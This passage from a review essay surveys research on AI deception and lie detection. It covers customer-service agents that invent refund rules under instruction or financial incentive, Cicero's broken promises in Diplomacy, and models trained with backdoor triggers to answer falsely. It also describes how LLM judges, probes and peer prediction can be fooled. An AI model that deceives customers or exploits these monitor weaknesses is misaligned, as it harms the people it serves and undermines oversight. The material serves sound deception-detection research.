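The difference may instead come from the prompts. Besides the order to lie, the instructed prompt includes the role and sample excuses mentioned earlier and an order to keep the customer's trust. One sample excuse is that refunds on closing accounts follow a special settlement path. If a model copies this excuse, anyone who checks the written policy can easily spot the lie. The researchers caution that they compared whole prompts and did not isolate the effect of an instruction to lie.

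In the refund cases, the incentive prompt also instructs the agent to avoid a cash refund "by any means available to you in the conversation". That means withholding something the customer is owed, though the prompt doesn't tell the agent to lie. A model that lies in response is partly following instructions, and we don't know how often it would lie if the prompt described only the shop's finances.

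The rules for updating trust also make instructed lies easier to catch. Each customer goes through fourteen cases in a row with the same agent and remembers earlier ones. If trust is *t* when the customer detects a lie, the software lowers it by

0.10 + 0.45 × *t*

If a customer's trust, *t*, starts at 0.85, it drops to 0.37 after one detected lie, to 0.10 after a second, and to zero after a third. The software raises trust by 0.10 × *t* × (1 − *t*) after an ordinary honest case, or by 0.24 × *t* × (1 − *t*) if the agent discloses the remedy. Both increases are zero when *t* is zero, so honest conduct can't restore trust after the third lie.

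Agents under instruction lie in most cases, so their customers quickly become sceptical and are already sceptical when they judge most of the lies. Under instruction, customers whose trust started at 0.50 ended at zero with ten of the 11 models. Under incentive, their trust fell by only 0.21 to 0.49 on average, depending on the model. Two customers with the same initial trust may therefore trust the agent very differently by the time they hear a given lie. But this probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because it should matter least for customers who start with little trust, and the gap for them was still 23 points.

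Part of the remaining gap comes from lies that did no lasting harm. In about 10% of the lies under incentive, the customer missed the false claim but the agent didn't withhold the remedy. This almost never happened under instruction. If an agent invents an obstacle and then gives way, the customer has little reason to accuse it.

The figures only weakly support the idea that lies prompted by an incentive are harder to catch. A better test would use prompts that differ only in whether they include an instruction to lie, and show the resulting lies about the same case to new customers with equal levels of trust.

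### Suspicion in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers just before the First World War. Each turn, they negotiate in private messages and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Players need allies to gain territory, but only one can win, so alliances tend to end in betrayal. A player can check a promise about a move as soon as the moves are revealed, but by then a broken promise may already have hurt their position.

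In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov and colleagues (2020) had players mark each message they sent as true or a lie, and say whether they believed each message they received. The ground truth is therefore the sender's own report of whether they were lying, which is more precise than a role label. In twelve games between people, senders marked 842 of 17,289 messages (4.9%) as lies.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) used the same method in 24 games of Diplomacy that included Cicero, a program Meta released in 2022. Cicero combines a language model with a separate system for planning moves. Each game had two to four human players, 69 in total, and copies of Cicero took the other places. The players knew a computer was taking part. Cicero won 20 of the games.

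People were very poor at catching one another's lies. They sent each other 2,276 messages and marked 45 of their own as lies. Recipients accused 162 messages of being lies, but only five of those (3%) were. They therefore caught 11% of the lies and wrongly accused 7% of the other messages. Accusing 162 messages at random would have caught about three lies, so five could easily be luck.

The detection rate is much lower than the 48% in laboratory studies of human lies, partly because the players judged far fewer messages to be lies. The players knew the game, had something at stake and could remember what the speaker had done before, but these advantages over laboratory judges don't seem to have helped much.

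Players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. Cicero doesn't mark which of its own messages are lies, so there is no equivalent ground truth for these accusations. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore used software to extract promised moves from the messages and compare them with the actual moves. By this measure, Cicero broke a commitment to a person in 0.76% of its messages, while people did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other and 1.2% of their messages to Cicero.

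It seems that people accused Cicero of lying about twice as often as they accused human players, although it broke its word about half as often. However, only about half of the broken commitments flagged by the detection software were real (a precision of 0.51), and the software could not recognise a false promise of alliance. A broken commitment also isn't necessarily a lie, since a player may mean to keep a promise and then change plans.

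Players may have been more suspicious of Cicero because it was a machine. They could usually tell which opponents were Cicero, and they got better at this as the game went on. They also lied to it more. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that 3.7% of all the messages people sent were lies to Cicero and 0.6% were lies to other people. As a share of the messages sent to each kind of recipient, the rates are about 5.3% and 2.0%. In the romance-scam experiment, by contrast, participants believed both partners were human and trusted the machine more. People may therefore be more wary of a speaker they know to be a machine, at least in a game where they expect betrayal. However, more of Cicero's messages may have sounded false for other reasons, such as mistakes about the state of the game.

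### Offers that are too good to be true

A listener can ask who would gain if an offer were false, instead of looking for signs of lying in the wording. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector based on this idea, called CTRL-D. It uses Cicero's value function, which estimates how good a combination of moves is for each player.

Suppose a player proposes that the recipient make a certain move and promises a move in return. Let V<sub>R</sub> be the value to the recipient and V<sub>P</sub> the value to the proposer. In each pair of brackets, the recipient's move comes first and the proposer's second. CTRL-D calculates three quantities:

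bait = V<sub>R</sub>(requested, promised) − V<sub>R</sub>(original plan, promised)

switch = V<sub>R</sub>(requested, promised) − V<sub>R</sub>(requested, betrayal)

edge = V<sub>P</sub>(requested, betrayal) − V<sub>P</sub>(original plan, betrayal)

The bait is what the recipient gains by agreeing if the proposer is honest. The switch is what the recipient loses if the proposer breaks the promise, and the edge is what the proposer gains when the recipient is deceived. A small neural network combines these numbers with a representation of the message's text to classify the message as deceptive or not.

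The researchers tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages from the games that Peskov and colleagues had collected, including 80 lies, all told by people. It flagged 20 messages as lies and was right about 19 of them (95%), so it caught 23.8% of the lies. Because it flagged so few messages, the 95% confidence interval for the share it got right runs from about 75% to nearly 100%.

For comparison, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B the state of the board and Cicero's prediction of the sender's moves, then asked it whether each message was deceptive. It caught 55.1% of the lies but flagged nearly half of all messages. Only 9.5% of the flagged messages were lies, compared with the 8% expected from flagging at random. The model often treated a difference between a proposal and Cicero's prediction as evidence of a lie, although a player usually has several reasonable moves. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model,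 so these results don't show how well a current leading model would do.

Wongkamjan and colleagues aimed to catch as many lies as possible, but their detector rarely flags anything as a lie. It missed 61 lies, 41 of which contained no explicit proposal that it could evaluate. Feigned loyalty or a false excuse may matter a great deal in the game without mentioning a particular move. Correcting the software's reading of the proposals by hand raised the detection rate to only 30%.

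On a larger collection of games that included people and Cicero, CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages, and human reviewers confirmed 72.7% of the flags. The reviewers checked whether the sender's moves matched the proposal, so they could miss other kinds of deception. Nobody had labelled all the lies in these games, so the share CTRL-D caught is unknown. The result also doesn't show how well CTRL-D detects deception by Cicero in particular.

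Levine recommends asking what a speaker stands to gain, and CTRL-D suggests that this can work when a program can calculate the gain. But that question would be less useful in customer service. The shop in KnownLieBench saves money whenever its agent denies a refund, whether or not the customer is entitled to one. A customer who knows this still needs the policy to tell whether a denial is false.

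### Measuring what the listener ends up believing

Counting lies misses how much harm each one does. A buyer may ignore an obvious lie about a house and be badly misled by a vague remark. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, therefore measure how far a conversation moves the listener's beliefs away from the truth. They call this belief misalignment:

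misalignment = (error after − error before) / number of messages from the speaker

The error is the sum of the differences between the listener's beliefs and the facts. Suppose a house is small and has no garage, and the buyer initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to "spacious" and 0.5 to "has a garage", so the error is 1. If the seller sends two messages praising the spacious rooms, and the buyer's probability for "spacious" rises to 0.9, the error becomes 1.4 and the misalignment is 0.4 / 2, or 0.2.

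Abdulhai and colleagues applied the measure to simulated conversations in which a model tried to sell a house, promote a healthy lifestyle, raise money for charity or divide up a set of items. They then had 20 people rate how deceptive the speaker was in 60 of these conversations. The correlations with the human ratings were as follows:

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
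| Size of belief change in any direction | 0.738 |
| Share of messages that a model calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of messages that a model calls false | 0.609 |
| A model's average rating of deceptiveness | 0.584 |

Belief misalignment agrees well with the human ratings, but only slightly better than the second measure does. If the correlation covers all 60 conversations, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.67 to 0.87. Like other labels based on human opinion, the ratings show only what looks deceptive to people.

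A language model plays the listener, and another model call estimates what that listener believes, so the measure includes no human listener's beliefs. The listener's prompt gives it no reason to suspect deception, and the underlying theory assumes that the listener takes nearly every stated fact as true. The score therefore estimates how badly a trusting listener would be misled, whereas KnownLieBench's detection rate depends on whether its customer objects.

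Belief misalignment also covers somewhat different cases from deception as defined here. It doesn't depend on what the speaker knew or wanted, so a hallucination that misleads the listener counts as much as a lie. Some omissions score zero because they leave the listener's error unchanged, as when a buyer wrongly assumes that there is a garage and the seller says nothing about it.

The absolute scores are hard to interpret. The raw measure is negative when a conversation brings the listener closer to the truth, but the published scores run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, 0.5 means no change. The average score when nobody told the model to deceive was 0.41, which would mean listeners ended up slightly better informed.

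Models generally scored higher when the prompt told them to deceive, but the size of the increase is unclear. Abdulhai and colleagues report a maximum of 31% in one place and more than 0.6 for two models in another. One of the two, GPT-4o-mini, already scored 0.48 on the same task without the instruction, so an increase of 0.6 would put it above the maximum score. Telling models to pursue their goal, without telling them to deceive, lowered misalignment when they divided items but could raise it in tasks with vaguer goals.

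## Automated judges of what a language model says

Many of the studies above relied on language models to judge other language models. For example, GPT-5.1 judged whether the agents in KnownLieBench had lied, and GPT-4-Turbo read the Mafia transcripts. Researchers use automated judges because there is too much text for people to read, and a company monitoring its chatbot has the same problem. If these judges are unreliable, monitoring will miss lies and some published lie rates will be wrong.

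### What a judge has access to

The simplest automated judge is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to read a transcript and classify whether it contains deception. It needs only the transcript, so a company can use it on a scammer's chatbot as well as on its own. Some models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a judge that can read this reasoning has much more evidence.

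If the model is still available, software can ask it further questions after a suspicious statement and feed the answers to a classifier. This doesn't require access to the model's inner workings.

Developers, and anyone else with a copy of the model, can also use a probe. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, learned from labelled lies and truths, and adds up the results to get a score for honesty. Probes may pick up traces of a lie that don't appear in the text, so they are a useful comparison for judges that only read the text.

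### A language model reads the transcript

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, used GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to label about 10,500 responses from three open models. Some prompts put these models under pressure to mislead someone, and others told them to give a false answer. GPT-5-Nano received the question, the model's reasoning and final answer, and a reference giving the true or honest answer. It had to identify who would be misled, what false belief they would form, and what evidence showed that this was deliberate. Its prompt listed ten innocent explanations, such as an ordinary mistake or obvious fiction, and told it not to flag a response when the evidence was unclear.

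Asad and colleagues compared a sample of these labels with the majority opinion of student annotators. Taking the human labels as correct, GPT-5-Nano caught 88.9% of the deceptive responses and accepted 88.6% of the others, and 94.4% of its accusations were right. The paper summarises its performance on deceptive responses with an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accusations that are right) with the detection rate:

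F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

GPT-5-Nano's F1 of 0.916 is good, but the sample makes it look better than it is. The published figures imply that about 68% of the human-labelled responses were deceptive, and a judge that flagged every response in such a sample would get an F1 of 0.81. If only 5% of responses were deceptive and GPT-5-Nano's true and false positive rates stayed the same, only about 29% of the responses it flagged would be deceptive. Asad and colleagues also left out the responses that annotators found unclear, which are presumably the hardest to judge.

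GPT-5-Nano also had the reference answer and the speaker's reasoning. The models that judged single Werewolf statements had neither and were right much less often, although their task was different because they had to guess which side a player was on.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

As a further check, Asad and colleagues gave 600 of the responses to three other models with the same prompt. GPT-5-Nano, which produced the labels that the paper relies on, had a kappa of 0.63 with Claude Sonnet 5, 0.60 with GPT-5.6 Luna and only 0.39 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed more closely with each other, giving the same label to 89.8% of the responses (a kappa of 0.80).

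Even a kappa of 1 wouldn't show that the judges were right. Suppose 100 of 200 responses are deceptive, but 40 of them show no sign of it in anything the judges can read. Two careful judges would both flag the 60 visible cases and clear the other 140, so they would agree perfectly and miss 40% of the deception. The four judges here had the same instructions and evidence, so they may well share some mistakes. As Asad and colleagues point out, there is no independent record of which responses were deceptive, so nobody can count those mistakes.

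When two judges give opposite verdicts on a response, one of them must be wrong. GPT-5-Nano and Gemini 3.8 Flash disagreed on 30.5% of the responses, so at least one of the two judges was wrong on about 15% or more of them.

The judges also flagged responses at different rates. GPT-5-Nano had flagged half of the sample, by design. The published agreement figures imply that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged about 47%, GPT-5.6 Luna 45% and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 25%. Researchers who used Gemini instead of GPT-5-Nano would therefore have found half as much deception in the same responses.

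### When the speaker is stronger than the judge

An LLM judge that knows less than the speaker may not recognise a false answer, and may even prefer it to a true one if it sounds better. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested this with copies of the same model, some answering honestly and others instructed to give false but very convincing answers. The speakers had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), and the judges had between 0.135 billion and 7 billion. The judge rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 10.

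When the speaker was 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, the marks predicted honesty worse than random guessing, which suggests that the judge tended to give false answers higher marks than true ones. However, the prompt didn't ask the judge to look for deception, and the judges that failed were small, with at most 3 billion parameters. The experiment shows that a judge can be fooled in this way, but it doesn't show how much larger the speaker would have to be to fool one of today's leading models.

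Qiu and colleagues propose an alternative, peer prediction, in which the judge doesn't need to know the answer. Economists developed the idea as a way to reward people for honest reports that nobody can check. Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, answer the same question separately. A third model, the expert, estimates how likely Bob was to give the answer he gave, first without seeing Alice's answer and then after seeing it. Alice's score is

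log P(Bob's answer | Alice's answer) − log P(Bob's answer)

If Alice's answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.4, she scores log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the estimate to 0.1, she scores −0.69. The models then swap roles. In a larger group, each model takes a turn helping to predict every other model.

The reasoning is that someone who knows the truth can help predict what others will say, including their likely mistakes, while an invented answer helps less. Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related, no speaker can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest.

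They also report that peer prediction works better when the speakers are larger relative to the expert because, they argue, a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and so depends more on what Alice says. In a test with one honest and one deceptive copy of a model, an expert with 360 million parameters gave the honest copy the higher score on 80% of questions, although the speakers were eight times its size.

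But the pattern is irregular. Across all the combinations in that test, the honest copy scored higher on 44 to 81% of questions, where chance is 50%. The best result came from an expert with 7 billion parameters and speakers with 1.5 billion, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. In a separate test of whether scores predicted correct answers, an expert with 7 billion parameters tended to give wrong answers slightly higher scores (a correlation of −0.16).

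There is also a theoretical difficulty when only two models answer. If the expert's probabilities are consistent with one another, then

log P(Bob | Alice) − log P(Bob) = log P(Alice | Bob) − log P(Alice)

Alice and Bob therefore get the same score for predicting each other, whichever of them is lying. The method can still discourage lying, because a lie lowers both scores, but it can't identify the liar. The differences that Qiu and colleagues measured between pairs must come from something else, such as inconsistencies in the expert's estimates.

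In larger groups, honest speakers can score higher because their answers help predict one another, but deceptive speakers who tell similar stories can benefit in the same way. In groups of four, with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive speakers scored higher when they made up at least half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest speakers still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

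Results also depended on the subject. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, almost zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction doesn't distinguish lies from mistakes, since an honest but badly mistaken answer may be as unhelpful to the expert as a lie.

### Asking the speaker unrelated questions

A judge can also test the speaker by asking it more questions. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) hypothesized in *How to Catch an AI Liar* that a model that has just lied will answer later questions differently from one that has been honest, even if the questions are unrelated to the lie.

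The researchers first needed answers that they could reliably label as lies. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly when asked normally, a precaution similar to KnownLieBench's knowledge check. They then prompted GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, to lie on some questions and answer others honestly.

After each statement, the software asks the speaker one of 48 fixed yes-or-no questions and records the answer. It then resets the conversation to just after the statement before asking the next question, so that no answer can affect another. Twenty-four questions are about lying, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie. Ten are factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The other fourteen have no right answer. One asks for a random choice between yes and no, and another is in an invented language.

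A logistic regression turns the answers into a probability that the original statement was a lie:

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), where z = w<sub>0</sub> + w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>48</sub>x<sub>48</sub>

Each *x* records whether the answer to one question was yes or no, and each *w* is a weight learned from examples. Pacchiardi and colleagues used 2,560 statements by GPT-3.5, half of them lies, and set aside 30% for testing. The detector does not require the true answer to the original question.

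They then tried the same detector, without retraining, on other kinds of lies:

| Source of the lies | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 told to lie, new topics | Above 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 told to lie about one topic only | 0.98 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned to lie, four versions | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to lie, five versions | 0.46 to 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 playing roles with a reason to lie | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5 agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.42 |

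The detector was nearly perfect when the model it was trained on had been told to lie. It did much worse when a model had an incentive to deceive rather than an instruction. In one such test, GPT-3.5 played a pet-shop assistant who had to sell a breed of dog prone to illness. KnownLieBench's simulated customers also caught fewer lies when the agent had only an incentive to lie.

Even the 0.76 may be too high, because the lies and truths in the role-play test followed different prompts. The honest statements came from versions of each scene that gave the model no reason to lie. The detector could have reacted to the prompt rather than the lie. For instance, a model playing a pressured salesman might answer questions about lying differently whether or not it has lied yet. A better test would compare lies and truths told by the same character in the same situation.

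Other results suggest that the detector measures a model's general readiness to lie. Its output correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with how often the model lied in its next answers. It could raise a false alarm when a model had been told to lie but hadn't yet done so, and it could miss a lie if the model had since been told to be truthful. But when Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones, the detector didn't flag them as lies. This suggests that it would ignore many honest mistakes, which is an advantage over checking facts.

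One example in Pacchiardi and colleagues' paper seems to be misprinted. After the model lied, the researchers told it to answer truthfully from then on, using one of two instructions with almost the same meaning. The detector gave a 76% chance of further lying after the first instruction and 17% after the second. The researchers say that the model's behaviour confirmed this, but the rates they report are in the reverse order, at 1% after the first and 28% after the second.

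A more capable liar might give innocent answers to questions about lying, so Pacchiardi and colleagues hope that the questions with no right answer will still expose it. These questions worked well in many tests, but often only when the detector had the model's exact probabilities for "yes" and "no". With only the plain answers, the detector's AUC was 0.55 for lies about a single topic and 0.62 in the role-plays, compared with 0.99 and 0.81 with the probabilities. Someone who can only read a chatbot's replies would therefore learn much less from these questions, unless they could estimate the probabilities well enough by asking each question many times. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest this method but don't test it.

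### Asking the speaker whether its answer is true

A more obvious approach is to ask the model whether it lied. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that this was useless with GPT-3.5, which never admitted to lying. Asad and colleagues got better results from newer models with less accusatory questions, asking each model to rate how likely its answer was to be factually correct and, separately, how firmly it could defend the answer.

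When the prompt hadn't requested a false answer, low correctness ratings predicted which responses GPT-5-Nano had flagged, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.72 to 0.83 for GLM-4.7-Flash. This isn't circular, because GPT-5-Nano hadn't seen the ratings, but the AUC measures agreement with another model's judgments. The paper's headline AUC of 0.99 also covers instructed falsehoods, which are easier to detect because the instruction to answer wrongly is an obvious basis for a low rating.

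Ratings of how firmly a model could defend its answer were a weaker sign of deception, but they were related to how persuasive the answer was. In 78% of comparisons between two deceptive answers to the same question, annotators said they would be more likely to follow the one with the higher rating. The model's own doubt about whether its answer is true would be more useful to them, but they normally don't see it.

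This method also depends on the model reporting its doubts. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer questions falsely when a message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. On average, two of these models rated their false answers 84% and 87% likely to be correct. For one of the two, neither rating separated false answers from true ones much better than chance.

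It isn't clear whether these false answers are lies. The models answer correctly without the trigger, so the false answers count as lies by the definition used here. But the models also claim to believe the false answers, and the training may have changed what they treat as true whenever the trigger appears.

### What probes add, and where they fail

A probe doesn't depend on what the speaker says about itself, but it learns from labelled examples and can learn the wrong lesson from them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The dataset has 8,916 responses by three models. Each question has a true answer the model gave as an ordinary assistant and a false one it gave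 in character.

In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that produced it. A probe could therefore do well just by recognising the character's prompt, the same weakness as in Pacchiardi and colleagues' role-plays. The second test removed this shortcut by placing both answers after the character's prompt.

Another test separated whether an answer was true from whether it followed instructions. The prompt might ask for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, 13, appeared in round brackets, and a wrong answer, 11, appeared in square brackets. A probe that detects falsehood should score the 13 as more truthful.

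The table gives the AUCs on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the eight probes and for a new one that von Klinski and colleagues built. An AUC well below 0.5 means the probe usually rated the false answer as more honest.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
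| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Statements after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| New probe: facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Several probes that looked good in the first test were worse than chance in the second. All five of the older probes in the table failed the bracket test. They had apparently learned to recognise obedience, because models usually follow their training when they tell the truth. The only older probe that passed, which is not in the table, had an AUC of 0.20 in the first test, so it is no more dependable.

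It is debatable whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying, since an actor deceives nobody if the audience knows it is a play. von Klinski and colleagues count the false answers as lies because the model contradicts what it says as an ordinary assistant and a user could be misled either way. Someone who disagrees could say that a probe that follows the character's beliefs is working properly. But this objection doesn't apply to the failures in the bracket test, because the wrong sum isn't part of any character's beliefs.

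The new probe's perfect score on the bracket test is unsurprising, because its training examples included cases in which the obedient answer was false. Its results with the characters are more impressive, because it wasn't trained on any. There are probably other misleading patterns that nobody has tested for. On Gemma 4 31B, a newer model, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the bracket test and two similar tests, but its AUC was only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

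von Klinski and colleagues did not test the 48-question method. It also learned from models under orders to lie or be honest, so it could have similar weaknesses, although its success with models fine-tuned to lie is some evidence against this.

An LLM judge could catch any of these falsehoods, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, from the text alone. Internal access should be more useful for claims that a reader can't check, such as what the speaker knows or plans to do, but so far probes don't seem to recover much of this information. Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) tested existing detectors, including both probes and text-only methods, on *Liars' Bench*, their large collection of model lies. The detectors did especially badly when the transcript alone couldn't settle whether the model had lied. Parrack and colleagues (2025) found a weak but encouraging improvement when monitors had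 a probe's scores rather than only the text.

### The shortage of reliable examples

To train or test these detectors, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such examples don't yet exist for the kind of deception that worries them most. They call this strategic deception, meaning that a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Jones and Bergen use the term more broadly, without regard to what the system intends.

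Smith and colleagues argue that to label a statement as strategic deception, a researcher must know what the model believes and what it is trying to do. Behaviour alone often doesn't reveal either. An opossum that plays dead fools predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. They also describe a dog that whines at the door to get into the garden, although it doesn't need the toilet. The dog may understand that whining misleads its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. The second explanation is more likely if it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical.

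The same doubt arises with a model trained with reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications. Its reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It could have been hiding its bias deliberately, or it could simply have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely but say that only further investigation could establish which it was.

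Role-play makes labels uncertain too, because a model may treat a fictional scene as a request to play a part. A prompt may also change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts its answer from another conversation may be lying, or it may sincerely hold a different view in the new context. This is a problem for any knowledge check run in a separate conversation, including those in KnownLieBench and in Pacchiardi and colleagues' experiments.

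Smith and colleagues consider several remedies and conclude that they help but are not sufficient. One is to look for lies instead of deception, which requires knowing what the model believes but not what it intends. Most of the studies in this section take a similar approach. This removes part of the difficulty, but von Klinski and colleagues still had to decide whose beliefs count when a model plays a character. Looking only for lies also leaves out deception by omission.

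Another remedy is to take labels from the model's written reasoning, as Asad and colleagues did. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models but doubt that it will always work. Asad and colleagues' four judges could all read the reasoning and still differed widely, so it doesn't settle every case even now.

Researchers can also train a model to deceive, so that they know when it should be deceiving. This approach is limited in the models with triggers, because their training may have produced a reflex or a changed belief rather than deception. Detectors that work on instructed lies may also fail on such models. Asad and colleagues report that Cooney and colleagues (2026) found a substantial drop in performance for methods based on activations or word probabilities.

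Examples of deception from real use would avoid artificial prompts and special training. But nobody would have checked beforehand what the model knew, so researchers would have to reconstruct it. They would also find only the cases that someone had noticed, and a detector that did well on those might still miss better-hidden ones.

The last possibility is that detectors trained on simple lies will also work on complex ones. The evidence is mixed. Pacchiardi and colleagues' detector kept some of its accuracy when it was trained on instructed lies and applied to role-plays, but several probes ranked the answers backwards after the prompt was changed. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers can't check whether a detector works on complex deception without reliable examples of it.

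These objections are less serious for everyday uses. If a company wants to know whether its service agent invents refund rules, it doesn't matter much whether the agent intends to deceive, because the company can check the agent's statements against its policy either way. Smith and colleagues accept that developers can often measure and correct such behaviour without a detector for intent. The shortage of examples matters most for a model that behaves well whenever it is being tested, because its behaviour may not reveal the problem to developers.

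## Machines judging human lies

Labelled lies are easier to collect from people than from language models, because a researcher can ask a volunteer to describe one real event and one invented one. Researchers have spent decades training software on such examples. Some of this software is right far more often than the people in Bond and DePaulo's review, who averaged 54%. This is the main support for the claim that machines match or beat people at detecting lies.

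The claim covers both trained classifiers and prompted models. A trained classifier is usually built only for this task, and learns from statements that researchers have labelled as true or false. A prompted model is a general language model, such as Gemini or Claude, used as an LLM judge. Trained classifiers have often been more accurate than people on the kind of statement they were trained on. Prompted models have mostly been about as accurate as people, but their biases vary a lot between kinds of statement.

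### What trained classifiers achieve

To build a classifier, researchers collect statements, label them truthful or deceptive, convert each text into numbers, fit a statistical model to the numbers and labels, and test it on other statements. The numbers can be counts of words about places or feelings, for example, or a language model's representation of the text's meaning.

Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of research. They found 289 reports describing 6,136 classifiers and pooled the results of 3,653 of them, tested on 97 datasets. Average accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) for equal numbers of lies and truths. The classifiers performed poorly when the numbers were unequal. When 90% of the statements belonged to one class, expected accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the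 90% a program would achieve by always giving the more common answer.

Newer methods have added little. Language models fine-tuned for the task were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than older statistical methods such as logistic regression, while large language models, which were mostly just prompted, were 1.2 points less accurate. The figure for large language models comes from only 12 reports, and the literature search covered work only up to the end of 2025, so it is weak evidence about the latest models.

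Loconte and colleagues conclude that lie detection from words has an accuracy ceiling of 70 to 75%. People who score transcripts by hand using a fixed list of criteria also reach about 70%, as do some special methods of questioning suspects. These averages are strikingly close, but they come from different statements, and their agreement doesn't prove that no method could do better.

The 74.4% also depends on labels that are often doubtful. Only 36 of the 289 reports (12.5%) used statements that someone could fully verify, such as descriptions of a video that the researchers had also seen. In another 38%, the researchers told people to lie or tell the truth but couldn't check what they wrote. In 26%, they inferred the label from sources such as a court's verdict or the opinion of human readers.

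Accuracy was 5.7 points higher with labels based only on instructions than with verifiable labels, and 5.2 points lower with labels inferred from plausible evidence, such as verdicts. For labels inferred from weak evidence, such as readers' impressions, the statistical model predicts an accuracy of 12.8%. Loconte and colleagues warn against taking this number literally, because nearly all of those labels come from one kind of online data and the analysis can't separate the effect of the label type from that of the data type.

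Some datasets may also let a classifier succeed without detecting lies. A quarter of the reports used the same collections of hotel reviews, in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A classifier could do well on these by learning how the two groups of writers differ, since travellers may mention different things from people paid to write about a hotel. Such a classifier might miss a dishonest review by a traveller, because it might still resemble other travellers' reviews.

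Testing a classifier on new data exposes this kind of shortcut, but only 24% of the classifiers were tested this way. On average, their accuracy was 4.7 points lower than that of classifiers tested within a single dataset. The gap is modest, but a new dataset can be anything from another batch of reviews to a completely different kind of lie. In *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the language model FLAN-T5 on personal opinions, memories and plans for the future. It reached 79% accuracy on the kinds of statement it was trained on, but fell to chance on a kind it hadn't seen. In *Building and benchmarking the motivated deception corpus*, a network trained on the hotel reviews was right only 47.2% of the time on LIAR, a collection of short political statements.

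People can also disguise their lies from a classifier by having a language model reword them. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* that a classifier often judged the reworded lies to be true.

Most of the reports studied complete fabrications, such as a review of a hotel the writer never visited. Outside the laboratory, a liar is more likely to tell a mostly true story and change the part that matters, which psychologists call an embedded lie. Someone making an insurance claim might describe a car accident accurately but exaggerate the damage. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) collected 2,088 statements, some truthful and some with embedded lies, and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to tell them apart. Its best accuracy was 64%, ten points below the pooled average, presumably because most of a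 statement with an embedded lie is true.

Selective publication may also raise the average, because researchers are more likely to publish a classifier that works. Loconte and colleagues didn't test for this bias statistically, but they reduced it by including unpublished preprints and every classifier in each report, not just the best one.

### Why 74% and 54% are not results from the same test

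The classifiers' average of 74% and people's average of 54% come from different statements and very different tasks, so they don't show that machines are 20 points better.

The classifiers had usually been trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled statements like those in the test, while Bond and DePaulo's judges had no labelled examples to learn from. A fairer comparison would give people the same practice or test the classifier on a kind of lie missing from its training data. A classifier may do no better than guessing on such lies, as happened with FLAN-T5.

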